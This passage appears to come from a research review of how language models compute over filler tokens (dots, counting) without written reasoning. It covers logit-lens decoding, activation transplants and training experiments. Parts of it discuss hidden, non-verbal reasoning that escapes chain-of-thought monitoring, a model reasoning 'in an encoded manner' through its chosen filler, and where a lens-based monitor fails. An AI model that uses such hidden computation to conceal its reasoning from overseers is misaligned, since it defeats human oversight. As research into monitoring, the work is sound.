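Filler can barely help a model that already solves nearly every problem. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication without filler, leaving less than two points to gain on either task. The researchers could not force it to answer immediately, so these baselines may include some working. Filler also does little for a model that can barely do the task. Run locally with ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B solved 0.9% of the arithmetic problems, and no filler type changed that. Baherwani and colleagues infer that the effect requires a minimum level of ability.

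Baseline accuracy doesn't explain every failure to gain from filler, however. Sonnet 4.5 started at 31.5% on arithmetic and gained 8.7 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5% and gained nothing. On multiplication, GPT-5.2 started at 33.2% and GLM-5 at 42.2%, and counting filler raised neither score.

The gain from filler depends on the task as much as on the model. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing from filler on nested arithmetic, where it scored 23.4%, but about 15 points on systems of equations, where it scored 31%. Both tasks involve dependent calculations, but nested arithmetic has more of them (five to seven, against four) and includes division and remainders. The equations also require the model to find the relevant definitions among distractors, a search it can spread over many positions. These results fit the view that filler helps with the parallel part of a problem, but the comparison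 is only suggestive because the two research teams used different prompts and filler lengths.

### Filler compared with a chain of thought

Baherwani and colleagues describe the gain from filler as small compared with the gain from a chain of thought on the same problems. Written working seems likely to take Opus 4.5 to nearly 100% on both tasks, because the calculations are short. On that rough assumption, counting filler provided 10 of the 28 available percentage points on multiplication and 11 of the 54 on arithmetic. For DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations, it provided 30 of 69. Filler works best on these tasks, and researchers picked them partly because the models had room to improve.

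A model that writes a chain of thought could get some of its benefit from the extra positions rather than the words. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests this by replacing a model's written reasoning with reasoning of similar length that the model wrote for a different question. If only the positions mattered, the probability of the original answer should stay about the same. The probability fell on average in every model tested, and the researchers conclude that the models were not performing invisible reasoning in their chains of thought.

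The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The drop shows that the words matter, but a chain of thought about another problem isn't neutral filler, because it often leads to a different answer that the model may follow. A model could also use the positions for some of its work and the words for the rest, and the swap would still lower the probability of its answer.

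## 2025 to 2026: what models compute over filler

A rise in accuracy doesn't show what a model does with the extra tokens. Four possible explanations each predict something different about the vectors inside the model.

- *Computation on the question.* The model recalls facts or works out intermediate values at the filler positions, and the answer position reads them. The vectors at the dots should then depend on the question, and changing them should change the answer.
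- *Activation shift.* Extra tokens change the size of the numbers inside the model in much the same way for every question. The filler would not have to read the question, and changing the numbers directly should give the same gain.
- *A cue.* Filler changes the model's manner of answering, for example by making a short, bare reply more likely. The model would do no extra work on the problem.
- *Internal search.* The model holds several candidate answers over the filler and settles on one. Those candidates should be readable from the vectors.

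More than one of these could be true of the same model. Testing them requires access to the model's internal state, so all the direct evidence comes from open-weights models.

### Attention moves from the question to the filler

Brauer and colleagues measured attention in DeepSeek V3 on the one-fact sums. With or without filler, the position that produces the answer puts 70% to 90% of its attention on the instructions and solved examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40 of 61. With filler, that share falls to 3% or 4%, and the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred.

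In the middle layers, 5% to 12% of the dots' attention in turn goes to the question, and at layer 40 about a fifth of the later dots' attention goes to the earlier ones. Information can therefore travel from the question to the dots, between the dots, and on to the answer. But the attention weights don't show that this happens. The answer position might attend to the dots only because they are nearby, without getting any useful information from them.

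### Reading intermediate values with the logit lens

The *logit lens* shows which tokens a vector from a middle layer most resembles. At the end of a forward pass, a model normalises the last layer's vector and multiplies it by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to a vector from an earlier layer. This often works because every layer adds to the same running vector, but it is unreliable in the early layers.

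Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to DeepSeek V3 at every layer and filler position while it solved two-fact sums with ten dots of filler. They ignored tokens that aren't numbers and counted how often the top number was the first addend, the second addend or the sum (74, 6 and 80 for the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon). The table gives the layer and filler position where each value was most often the top number, on the 244 sums that the model got right.

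| Value | Position | Layer | Top number matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | the label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second addend | one of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first addend appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum only in the last layers, just before the answer. The same layout appeared in Kimi K2, with counting as filler, and with fifty dots. The label also follows the question without adding information about it, so it gives the model an extra position, as a dot does. Without filler, the addends were harder to read and did not separate by position.

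When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, the lens still showed both addends over the filler, but not the sum. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model recalled the facts but failed to add them. The sum's absence is partly guaranteed, because in the last layers before the answer the lens shows what the model is about to output, which in a wrong answer isn't the correct sum. Readings pooled over the filler positions are better evidence. In these, the correct sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 2.0% of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 11.2% and 0.7%.

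This may explain why filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on two-fact sums by only 3 points. The extra positions give the model more room to recall the facts, but the addition needs both of them and still has to fit into the last layers. The models fail differently on other tasks. When they had to name a letter in a capital city's name, the city was harder to read in wrong answers than in right ones, so some of those errors probably came from a failed recall.

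Brauer and colleagues compared a model's computation on 500 systems of equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Computation over filler therefore looks more like a single pass through the layers, spread across positions, than like a silent chain of thought. The comparison was visual and covered one task, without a numerical test.

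They ran these analyses on copies of the models compressed to 4 bits. The two-fact readings were about the same on DeepSeek V3's original 8-bit version, except that the position where the second addend was clearest shifted by four. The Jacobian lens, which accounts for how later layers would transform a vector, found all three values at the same positions and layers with accuracies within 2 points, so the choice of lens is unlikely to have created the pattern.

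### Replacing the filler's contents

A value can be readable at a dot even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the answer depends on what the dots hold, Brauer and colleagues moved the dots' contents from one problem (the *donor*) to another (the *target*). Suppose the target is Elizabeth I's age at death plus 40, which is 109, and the donor is Kierkegaard's age at death plus 40, which is 82.

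1. The model processes both prompts, and the researchers save both KV caches.
2. They overwrite the target's keys and values at the filler positions, in every layer, with the donor's. The target's question stays as it was.
3. The model produces its answer from the mixed cache.
4. They record where the donor's answer, 82, ranks among all possible next tokens.

Across 500 such pairs with a hundred dots, the donor answer's rank improved from 96 to 11. The model gave the donor's answer outright in 13% of pairs, and in 22% of those where it had originally got the donor problem right and the target problem wrong.

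The result also held on equation problems, which don't require recalled facts. In 409 pairs that differed only in the middle value of the chain, the transplant improved the donor answer's rank from 236 to 15. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so the changes usually came from disrupting the calculation rather than replacing it.

The two-fact sums allow a finer test, because the two addends are readable at different positions. The researchers chose pairs of problems that shared one element but not the other, and used fifty dots, which gave 53 filler positions. They labelled a position as holding an addend if, in at least one layer, that addend was the lens's top number in more than 15% of problems. They then transplanted either only the labelled positions or only the others.

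| Positions replaced | Rank improvement | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| *First addend differs* | | |
| All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| The 12 that hold the first addend | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |
| *Second addend differs* | | |
| All 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| The 16 that hold the second addend | 49 places | 1.1% |
| The other 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

Swapping activations at twelve positions produced 93% of the effect of swapping them at all 53, while swapping them at more than three times as many other positions had little effect. This is the best evidence that a model works on the question while processing filler. A general shift in activations, or a cue about the answer format, would be the same in the donor and the target, so swapping it would not favour the donor's answer.

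The test is less informative about how much of the uplift comes from this computation. The target's question remained in the cache, so the answer position could still use it directly, which probably explains why full swaps were rare. A transplant shows that the answer depends on the filler's contents, but it doesn't show that the model would have failed without the dots, because it might then have computed the same value elsewhere.

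### Recovering the hidden steps without knowing them

Making the heatmaps behind these findings requires knowing the correct intermediate values in advance, which someone monitoring a model wouldn't. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that starts from the hidden vectors alone and needs no training or labelled examples.

1. Save the residual stream at every layer and every filler position.
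2. Apply the logit lens to each vector from layer 30 upwards. From each token's probability, subtract its average over all problems at that layer and position:

$$r_e(t) = P_e(t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e'=1}^{N} P_{e'}(t)$$

Here $P_e(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in problem $e$, and $N$ is the number of problems. Tokens that are likely in every problem, such as punctuation, drop out. The 30 highest scores are kept.

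3. Add up each token's scores across all layers and positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acts as a judge and guesses what the model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

In one of these lists, the highest-ranked tokens include the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so the list seems to contain both facts and a trace of the result.

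The table shows, as a percentage of the problems the model answered correctly, how often the correct intermediate value was among the top two tokens, or among the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact sums, both addends had to be among them.

| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
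| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 scored 80.6% on two-fact sums without a judge. When the judge received the token list from a different problem, the judge's accuracy fell to about 1%, so it wasn't guessing typical values.

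Subtracting the average helps with some kinds of filler and hurts with others. With ten dots as filler, it raised Sonnet's score on two-fact sums from 73.8% to 82.4%. With counting as filler, Haiku's first ten guesses contained both addends in 79.1% of problems after the subtraction, down from 90.6%. Digits are common at those positions in every problem, so the subtraction removes some that matter.

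### How much the judge contributes

The gap between 35.2% and 82.3% on DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums doesn't show whether Sonnet reads the values from the list or works them out, so Brauer and colleagues ran two controls. When they removed every token that wasn't a number, Sonnet's accuracy fell to 36.4%, about the same as reading off the top two numbers. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct addends with random numbers, it fell to 39.2%. For Kimi K2, accuracy was 73.1% with only the numbers and 28.2% with the random addends.

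The researchers conclude that the judge selects numbers already in the list rather than generating its own. The control with random numbers only partly supports this. Sonnet still named both addends in 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's problems after the researchers removed them, presumably because it recognised the elements' names and knew their atomic numbers. Those names come from the question, so the model can represent "boron" at a dot without having recalled that boron is element 5. The scores without a judge are therefore the safer measure of what the model computed, and for DeepSeek V3 they are much lower than the judged scores on two-fact sums.

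The system of equations avoids this problem because its variables have meaningless names, which give the judge nothing to infer from. The judge added almost nothing to the direct reading. The procedure also looked for a value that the model had to calculate. This middle value was among the top five numbers in 94.8% of problems, compared with only 21.9% for the starting number, which the prompt gives outright, so the model is evidently not just copying the question at the dots.

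The judge's prompt also contained hints. On the addition tasks, it specified that the model was doing a calculation and how many numbers to look for. Naming the type of answer, such as a city, raised the judge's accuracy on capitals by up to 13 points.

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks like these, where the model has no reason to hide anything. They chose the tasks because each has an intermediate value with a name. The lens can't detect computation that happens in the attention pattern or in directions that don't correspond to vocabulary. A plan or an intention to deceive may not correspond to a single token, although a judge might infer it from related words. The procedure also needs the model's hidden vectors, so outsiders can't apply it to Claude, Gemini or GPT models.

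### Patching and probing Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B 100 filler tokens on the variable counting task. Animal names raised its accuracy a lot, and Fibonacci numbers raised it a little. Fifty animal tokens followed by fifty Fibonacci tokens kept most of the benefit of animal names alone. The reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone, so the early filler positions seem to matter most.

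They then copied the residual stream of the animal filler into a run with Fibonacci filler, at one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in accuracy came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals} - \text{Fibonacci}}$$

A recovery of 1 means that the patched run did as well as the animal run.

| Layer patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
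| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Patching a single position had no useful effect. Baherwani and colleagues infer that the benefit arises in early layers and is spread across the whole filler. The evidence supports the spread well, but not the early origin. At layer 0, the residual stream holds little more than the tokens themselves, so patching the whole filler there amounts to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals, and a recovery near 1 is expected. The decline in recovery at later layers is more informative. A patch at layer 70 affects only what later layers read, and it no longer helps, so the answer position has probably read the useful information from the filler between about layers 30 and 70.

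The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the average of the filler's vectors at a given layer. Chance is 20%. At layer 75, the probe reached 70.0% with animal filler, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% with no filler. The animal filler's vectors therefore contain more information about the answer, which can only have come from the code. The probe scores are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of about 150 problems and a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. The gap at layer 75 is large enough to take seriously, but the 9-point gap at layer 15, where Baherwani and colleagues place the start of the advantage, is less certain. As they point out, a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use.

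### Uplift when the filler cannot read the question

The result hardest to reconcile with the idea that models compute on the question over filler also comes from Qwen3-235B. Baherwani and colleagues had the model multiply four-digit numbers with no solved examples, and blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text. The answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler. Under this mask, the filler's vectors are the same for every problem, so they can't hold any work on a particular one.

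Counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without the mask and to 60.7% with it. A gain of under 4 points on 1,000 problems could be noise, but filler also helped in a second set of runs, and by more. In those runs the model scored 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with it and 48.8% with the filler cut off from all earlier text. Baherwani and colleagues don't explain why the score without filler was 15 points lower in the second set, so comparing figures across the two sets is risky.

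The gain also remained when the filler couldn't read the question in a test with ten solved examples and random numbers as filler. Accuracy was 63.9% without filler, 67.0% with it and 67.5% when the filler couldn't read the question. The researchers also report that accuracy with counting filler fell by 2.7 points when the filler tokens couldn't read each other and by 0.9 points when they couldn't read the question. Runs that should have been identical differed by up to 3.6 points, so the comparison can't show which connections mattered more.

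Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the benefit in this setting comes from redistributed attention or a change in token positions. Filler may also act as a cue to answer with a bare number. In the first test with no examples, filler raised the average log-probability of the correct answer by 0.63, which nearly doubles the geometric mean of its probability, yet accuracy rose by less than 4 points. A cue could explain this difference, because making the model more certain of giving a bare number would raise the probability of many correct answers that it already ranked first.

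### The activation-shift account

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* offers a detailed mechanism for a benefit that doesn't depend on the question. Putting a long run of slashes between the system prompt and the question raised the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These models almost certainly wrote out their reasoning, so the gains don't show how much filler helps models that give only an answer.

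The explanation starts from the fact that a token's attention weights always add up to 1. If the slashes take 10% of the attention, every other token's weight shrinks to 90% of what it was. All the slashes also contribute nearly the same value, so together they add almost the same vector for every question. The output of attention for a word in the question becomes

$$\text{new output} = \lambda \cdot \text{old output} + \Sigma$$

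where $\lambda$ is the share of attention left for the original tokens (0.9 here) and $\Sigma$ is the vector that the slashes add. According to the researchers' analysis, this changes the feed-forward step of the first layer so that fewer of its activations are close to zero and more are large. They found that digits, operators and conjunctions have an unusually high share of near-zero activations, and suggest that a small push helps the model to use these tokens.

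To test the idea, they left out the slashes and directly pushed near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.0% to 45.8%, compared with 44.9% with the slashes. It raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's from 72.4% to 73.4%, compared with 75.0% with the slashes. Changing activations can therefore produce gains of a similar size without extra tokens. This doesn't prove that slashes work the same way, especially since the size of the push had to be tuned and badly chosen settings lowered accuracy.

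The account fits poorly with the filler that helped DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It depends on tokens with nearly identical values, and the researchers found that replacing the slashes with a random sentence was harmful. On DeepSeek V3, though, counting and the alphabet work about as well as dots. The position of the filler is a bigger mismatch. In the slash experiments, filler helped only before the question. At the end of the prompt, it made the model repeat the slashes, and accuracy fell to zero. For DeepSeek V3 and Opus 4.5, filler helped only after the question. The researchers also say that their analysis covers only the first layer and ignores what happens at the meaningless tokens themselves, which is where the values in DeepSeek V3 appear.

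### Cues and internal search

Some filler acts as a cue. For example, animal names made Qwen3.5-397B stop giving short answers. But cues can't explain the transplant results, because the donor's filler had the same dots, length and format as the target's.

The evidence for internal search is weaker. Baherwani and colleagues proposed it after training Qwen3-235B with filler. Training raised the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers was correct, but hardly changed the accuracy of a single answer. They speculate that the model explores several candidate answers over the filler, but say they have no direct evidence. More variety among the sampled answers would be enough to produce this pattern.

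In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, changing activations directly, without filler, also made models' outputs more varied and raised the chance that one of three samples was correct. The readings from DeepSeek V3 look like one calculation rather than a set of competing answers. When the top number wasn't the middle value in a system of equations, it was another quantity from the same problem in 95% of cases, usually the next step in the chain. If the model were searching over answers, more of the numbers should have belonged to no step. But the procedure pools many layers and positions, so it could miss candidates that appear only briefly.

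### Whether the findings conflict

The transplants and the masking tests support opposite conclusions, but they used different models and tasks. Brauer and colleagues ran the transplants on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with five examples and tasks that split into short steps of recall and addition. The masking tests used Qwen3-235B on multiplication, where most gains from filler were a few points. Qwen models may make less use of filler to compute, since Qwen 3 480B also gained little in Brauer and colleagues' tests. Other experiments, which added slashes before the question for small models that reason in writing, have little in common with either set of tests.

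The results differ by task even within Qwen3-235B. Probes suggest that filler tokens collect information about the code when the model counts variables, while masking shows that they don't need to attend to the question when the model multiplies. No one has reported a masking test on variable counting or a probe on multiplication, so the difference could come from the task or the method.

Most plausibly, filler has a small general effect, independent of the question, in many models, and some large models also use it to compute. In DeepSeek V3, computation seems to matter more than the general effect, because the gains are large and filler placed before the question doesn't help. Brauer and colleagues didn't block the filler tokens from attending to the question and measure the remaining gain, so how much more it matters is unknown.

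## 2026: which training makes a model use filler

DeepSeek V3 can work on a problem over a row of dots, although its developers did not train it for this. Some part of ordinary training must therefore teach the skill, at least to some models. There are three main candidates:

- *Scale.* A bigger model has more capacity for computations that run side by side, and may need a certain amount of it before extra positions become useful.
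- *Pretraining data.* When a model learns to predict a word, the training signal also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that the word attends to. This favours doing useful work early, even at a comma, and a model might carry the habit over to dots.
- *Reinforcement learning on written reasoning.* To build a reasoning model, developers have it write many chains of thought for each problem and reinforce the ones that end in a right answer. The model might learn from this to use whatever stands between a question and its answer.

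A developer could also train a model on filler directly, which researchers have tried in several ways.

### What existing models can tell us

The most useful comparison is between Kimi K2 and its successor, Kimi K2.5. Brauer and colleagues describe Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 as trained without reinforcement learning for chain of thought, and K2.5 as trained with it. On two-fact sums, filler raised K2's accuracy by about 8 points and K2.5's by about 9. If the description is right, a model can learn to use filler without reinforcement learning for chain of thought, and in the Kimi family that training added little to the gain from filler.

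The comparison has weaknesses. Developers sometimes use reinforcement learning on maths or code in models that they don't present as reasoning models, so "without" may be too strong. Moonshot also made changes besides the reasoning training between the two versions, such as training K2.5 on images. And Brauer's team tested K2.5 only with its written reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether this kind of training changes what a model computes silently when it can also reason in writing.

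Some of the results are consistent with larger models gaining more. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, and both gain clearly, while Qwen 3 480B gained a few points on one task and Qwen3-235B gains only in some settings. But these models are mixtures of experts, so their size ranking depends on whether we count all parameters or only those used for each token. By the second count, DeepSeek V3 (37 billion) is larger than Kimi K2 (32 billion).

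Release date is a worse predictor of which models benefit from filler. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, benefits, but GLM-5, released in February 2026, showed no significant gain on either of Baherwani's tasks, although it had plenty of room to improve on multiplication.

These cases show that a model doesn't benefit from filler just because it is recent. They can't show which factor matters, because a newer model is usually larger, trained on newer text (including more reasoning written by other models) and given more reinforcement learning. Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes or training data of Gemini and Claude, which have some of the clearest gains. With only a few model families to compare, size, newer text and reinforcement learning could each explain the results if we allow an exception or two.

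### Reinforcement learning with filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen Qwen3-235B's ability to use filler by training all its parameters on four-digit multiplication and on nested arithmetic. They chose this model because it has open weights and benefits from filler only in a narrow range of settings.

Each prompt had ten solved examples, with filler types drawn at random from the 17 used in the other tests. The model then wrote its own filler and an answer. The instructions prohibited it from showing its work but allowed it to reason "in an encoded manner" by choosing and ordering the filler. This was a looser test than one with fixed dots, because the sequence the model picked for each problem could carry information.

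For every problem, the model produced 32 attempts. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the answer was exactly right and 0 otherwise. The training then compared each attempt with the average for that problem:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\bar{R} + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$, $\bar{R}$ is the average over the 32 attempts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If only one attempt is right, it scores +31 and the others score −1. If 24 are right, each of those scores only about +0.33. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard problems. The researchers replaced problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, because these give no signal.

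They applied these scores only from the word "Answer:" onwards. The updates can still change how the model computes the vectors at the filler positions, because the answer depends on those vectors.

On multiplication, the model settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits as filler after about 30 training steps, but on arithmetic its choice of filler was still shifting late in training. It also generated its own lists, including cities, shapes and unusual animals.

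The choice of filler affects the answer, which Baherwani's team take as a sign that the model found useful filler. But the training never directly reinforced the filler that preceded a right answer, so the model's preferences for certain filler are weak evidence that the filler is useful.

Before training, the NATO alphabet raised accuracy by 2.9 points. After 114 steps of training on multiplication, it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while counting and ellipses helped most, by about 2 points each. Differences this small could be noise, and they provide no evidence that the model had learned to pick the filler that helped it.

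The gain that prompted the idea of an internal search was in *pass@8* (at least one of eight sampled answers is right), with hardly any in *pass@1* (a single answer is right). Pass@8 can rise without pass@1 when a model's answers become more varied. Suppose one model solves half the problems every time and the rest never, while another has an even chance on every problem each time it answers. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@8 of 50% and the second 99.6%. Even on pass@8, filler raised the trained model's score by only about one point over sampling without filler on multiplication, and not much more on arithmetic.

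Baherwani and colleagues suggest testing their speculation about a search by sampling many answers from the same stored filler states. This would also rule out the simpler explanation that the eight attempts varied because their filler differed.

More importantly, filler did not significantly improve the model's accuracy after training. On 10,000 problems, the model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% with prefilled random numbers and 73.30% with random numbers it wrote itself. With this many problems, a gain of more than about two points would have been detectable.

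The model mostly learned the task and its format. Without solved examples, its multiplication score rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, still slightly below the 69.6% that the untrained model reached with ten examples. Training scored only the answers, so the model could earn the same reward by multiplying better in an ordinary forward pass, without using filler. The design resembles the filler-only training that failed in Pfau's 3SUM experiments, where the answer was also the only signal. The run covered only about 3,600 problems, so longer training might still work.

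### Copying filler from a model that uses it

Baherwani and colleagues also tried supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. They had Claude Opus 4.5, which does gain from filler, generate answers with filler to arithmetic problems, and trained Qwen3-235B on them. They varied three things:

- the filler, which was either counting to 100 or ellipses;
- the training target, which was either the whole output or only the answer;
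- the problems, which were either the full set or only those that Opus 4.5 solved with filler.

Qwen3-235B learned to reproduce the filler, but its accuracy improved just as much without filler. The researchers had expected this because Opus 4.5 does its work in its internal vectors, and the numbers from 1 to 100 contain no trace of that work for another model to imitate.

The task made success less likely, because Qwen3-235B solved only 11% of these problems before training and none of the 17 filler types helped it. The researchers also used LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves compute by training small matrices added to a frozen model, and this may be too limited to teach a new way of computing. Goyal and colleagues had similarly found that pause tokens gave much larger gains when they were already present in pretraining.

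### Replacing written steps with padding

Supervised finetuning fails when the training text doesn't show what the model should compute over the filler. One solution is to start with written steps and gradually replace them with empty positions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that this can work for a simplified transformer.

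The task is a version of parity. The input is a row of $n$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them, but the model isn't told which ones. With $n = 30$ and $k = 16$, there are about 145 million possible sets of positions. A guess with 15 of the 16 positions right does no better than a random one, so training on the answer alone doesn't show which way to adjust the model. There is a proof that methods that learn from slightly noisy gradients can't learn this task from any reasonable number of examples.

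Written steps make the problem easy by splitting it into pairs. Suppose the four secret numbers are +1, −1, −1 and −1. The first pair multiplies to −1 and the second to +1, and multiplying those two results gives the answer, −1. To learn the first step, the model has to find the correct pair among the 435 pairs of 30 inputs, and that pair predicts the step perfectly.

With 16 secret numbers, there are 15 such products, in levels of eight, four, two and one. The curriculum, which Huang and colleagues call Log-ICoT, has one stage for each level:

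1. The model sees all the steps and learns to predict them. The first layer learns the eight products of the lowest level.
2. Zeros replace those eight products. The first layer still computes them at the same positions, and the second layer learns to multiply its results.
3. Zeros also replace the next four products, and the third layer learns the level above.
4. Only the answer is left to predict, and the fourth layer learns to compute it.

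Earlier methods of this kind remove one written step at a time, which would take 15 stages here. At the end of training, the model answers in a single pass over the input and a row of zeros. The zeros are the same for every problem, so they are filler in the strict sense, but each one serves the function of the written step it replaced.

According to the theorem, a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers learns the task this way with one update per stage and a number of examples that grows only polynomially with $n$. In an experiment with $n = 30$ and $k = 16$, the four-layer model reached 100% accuracy. Its error jumped each time the researchers removed a level, then quickly fell back to near zero. In the trained model, each position attended almost entirely to the two numbers it had to multiply.

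Huang and colleagues make learning much easier for the simplified model. They train only the attention weights, fix in advance which layer writes to which positions, restrict attention so that each level reads only the levels below it, and round the weights after each update so that finished layers don't change. They acknowledge that a language model would need some way to divide its reasoning into stages, which is hard when the problem has no clear hierarchy. The result shows how training could teach a model to use filler, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek V3 learned this way.

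### Abstract tokens that the model chooses

A model could write its reasoning in tokens that mean nothing to people. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) add 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and train the model to write up to 128 of them before it responds. They call this sequence an abstract chain of thought.

Abstract tokens can hold information that fixed filler, such as a row of fifty dots, cannot, because the model picks a new sequence for each question. A sequence of 128 tokens, each chosen from 64 options, can hold up to 768 bits. Each choice can also depend on the ones before it, which allows serial computation, as in a written chain of thought.

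The abstract tokens start out meaningless, so training begins with a warm-up that alternates between two parts. In the first, the model trains on the question, a written chain of thought, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the written reasoning but the answer cannot, so the reasoning can affect the answer only through the abstract tokens. In the second, the researchers remove the written reasoning, and the model learns to produce abstract tokens from the question alone. After three rounds, they apply reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring the responses.

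The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The token counts include both the reasoning and the response.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens, finetuning only | 78.6 | 142 |
| Written steps removed in stages | 88.6 | 169 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 |
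| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 |
| Written reasoning, finetuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 |

The full method scored within two points of trained written reasoning while using 11.6 times fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning without the warm-up scored below the untrained model on every benchmark for all four models. Finetuning with pause tokens also scored below the untrained model wherever the researchers tried it. These results fit Baherwani's finding that reinforcement learning failed to teach a model to use filler with no prior link to reasoning.

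But the untrained model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, so the table compares pause tokens with written reasoning and doesn't show how much pauses help a model that must answer at once. The short-output scores are also surprisingly high. The pause-token model solved 79% of a set of competition problems while writing almost nothing but pauses, a better score than a specialised 7-billion-parameter maths model got with written reasoning in the slash experiments. The problems have been public since 2021, so the models may remember some answers.

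The method doesn't remove written reasoning on harder problems. On AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, the trained model used 3,438 tokens on average. At most 128 of these can be abstract tokens, so the rest must be ordinary text, probably including working.

Ramji and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the abstract tokens carry information. First, shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because scrambling a counting sequence, which carried no information about the problem, also lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by about 10 points. The better evidence comes from changing the size of the vocabulary. With a single abstract token, the model can vary only the length of the sequence, much as with dots. Accuracy rose as the vocabulary grew, up to about 64 tokens, so being able to choose among tokens helped.

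### Why developers might train for it

If 200 prefilled filler tokens could replace some written reasoning, answers would be cheaper and faster. A model reads its input in one parallel pass, which keeps the processor busy. It writes its output one token at a time, and the processor spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. Baherwani and colleagues point out that this gap is growing because processors are gaining computing speed faster than memory bandwidth. The actual savings depend on how a company runs its models, and filler that a model writes itself doesn't have this advantage.

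Hidden computation is also harder to copy. Competitors can train a model on another model's written reasoning, but the failed attempt to teach Qwen3-235B with filler from Opus 4.5 suggests that they would gain little from training on filler. Baherwani's team expect leading developers to pursue this kind of training, though they cite no developer that has trained a commercial model on filler. The gains so far are small compared with those from written reasoning, which weakens the incentive to pursue it.

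### An experiment that would separate the causes

To identify which training makes a model use filler, researchers need models that differ in only one respect. DeepSeek has published part of such a set: the base model behind V3, V3 itself, and R1, a reasoning model it trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. All three have the same size and pretraining data. If filler already makes the base model more accurate when the prompt contains solved examples, pretraining is enough. If filler helps only R1, or helps it much more, reinforcement learning on written reasoning is the likely cause.

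To separate the effect of scale from that of pretraining data, researchers would need to train several models of different sizes on the same text, and models of one size on different texts. Those texts could differ in how much reasoning with independent steps they contain, the kind of reasoning that taught Pfau's small models to use dots. Few groups outside the large companies can afford to do this at the scale of DeepSeek V3.

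In all these tests, the researchers would have to prefill the filler so that no model could reason in words. They would also have to choose problems that each model solves some of the time. They should repeat each test with the filler blocked from attending to the question, because otherwise a model that only answers in a better format would look like one that had learned to compute over dots.

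## 2026: whether answer-only time horizons should be measured with filler or repetition

A model's *50% time horizon* is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. Measured without written reasoning, it estimates how much work the model can do when it answers directly, which uplift on a synthetic task doesn't measure. If filler or repetition raises a model's answer-only accuracy, it also lengthens this horizon, so researchers have to decide whether to include it in the test.

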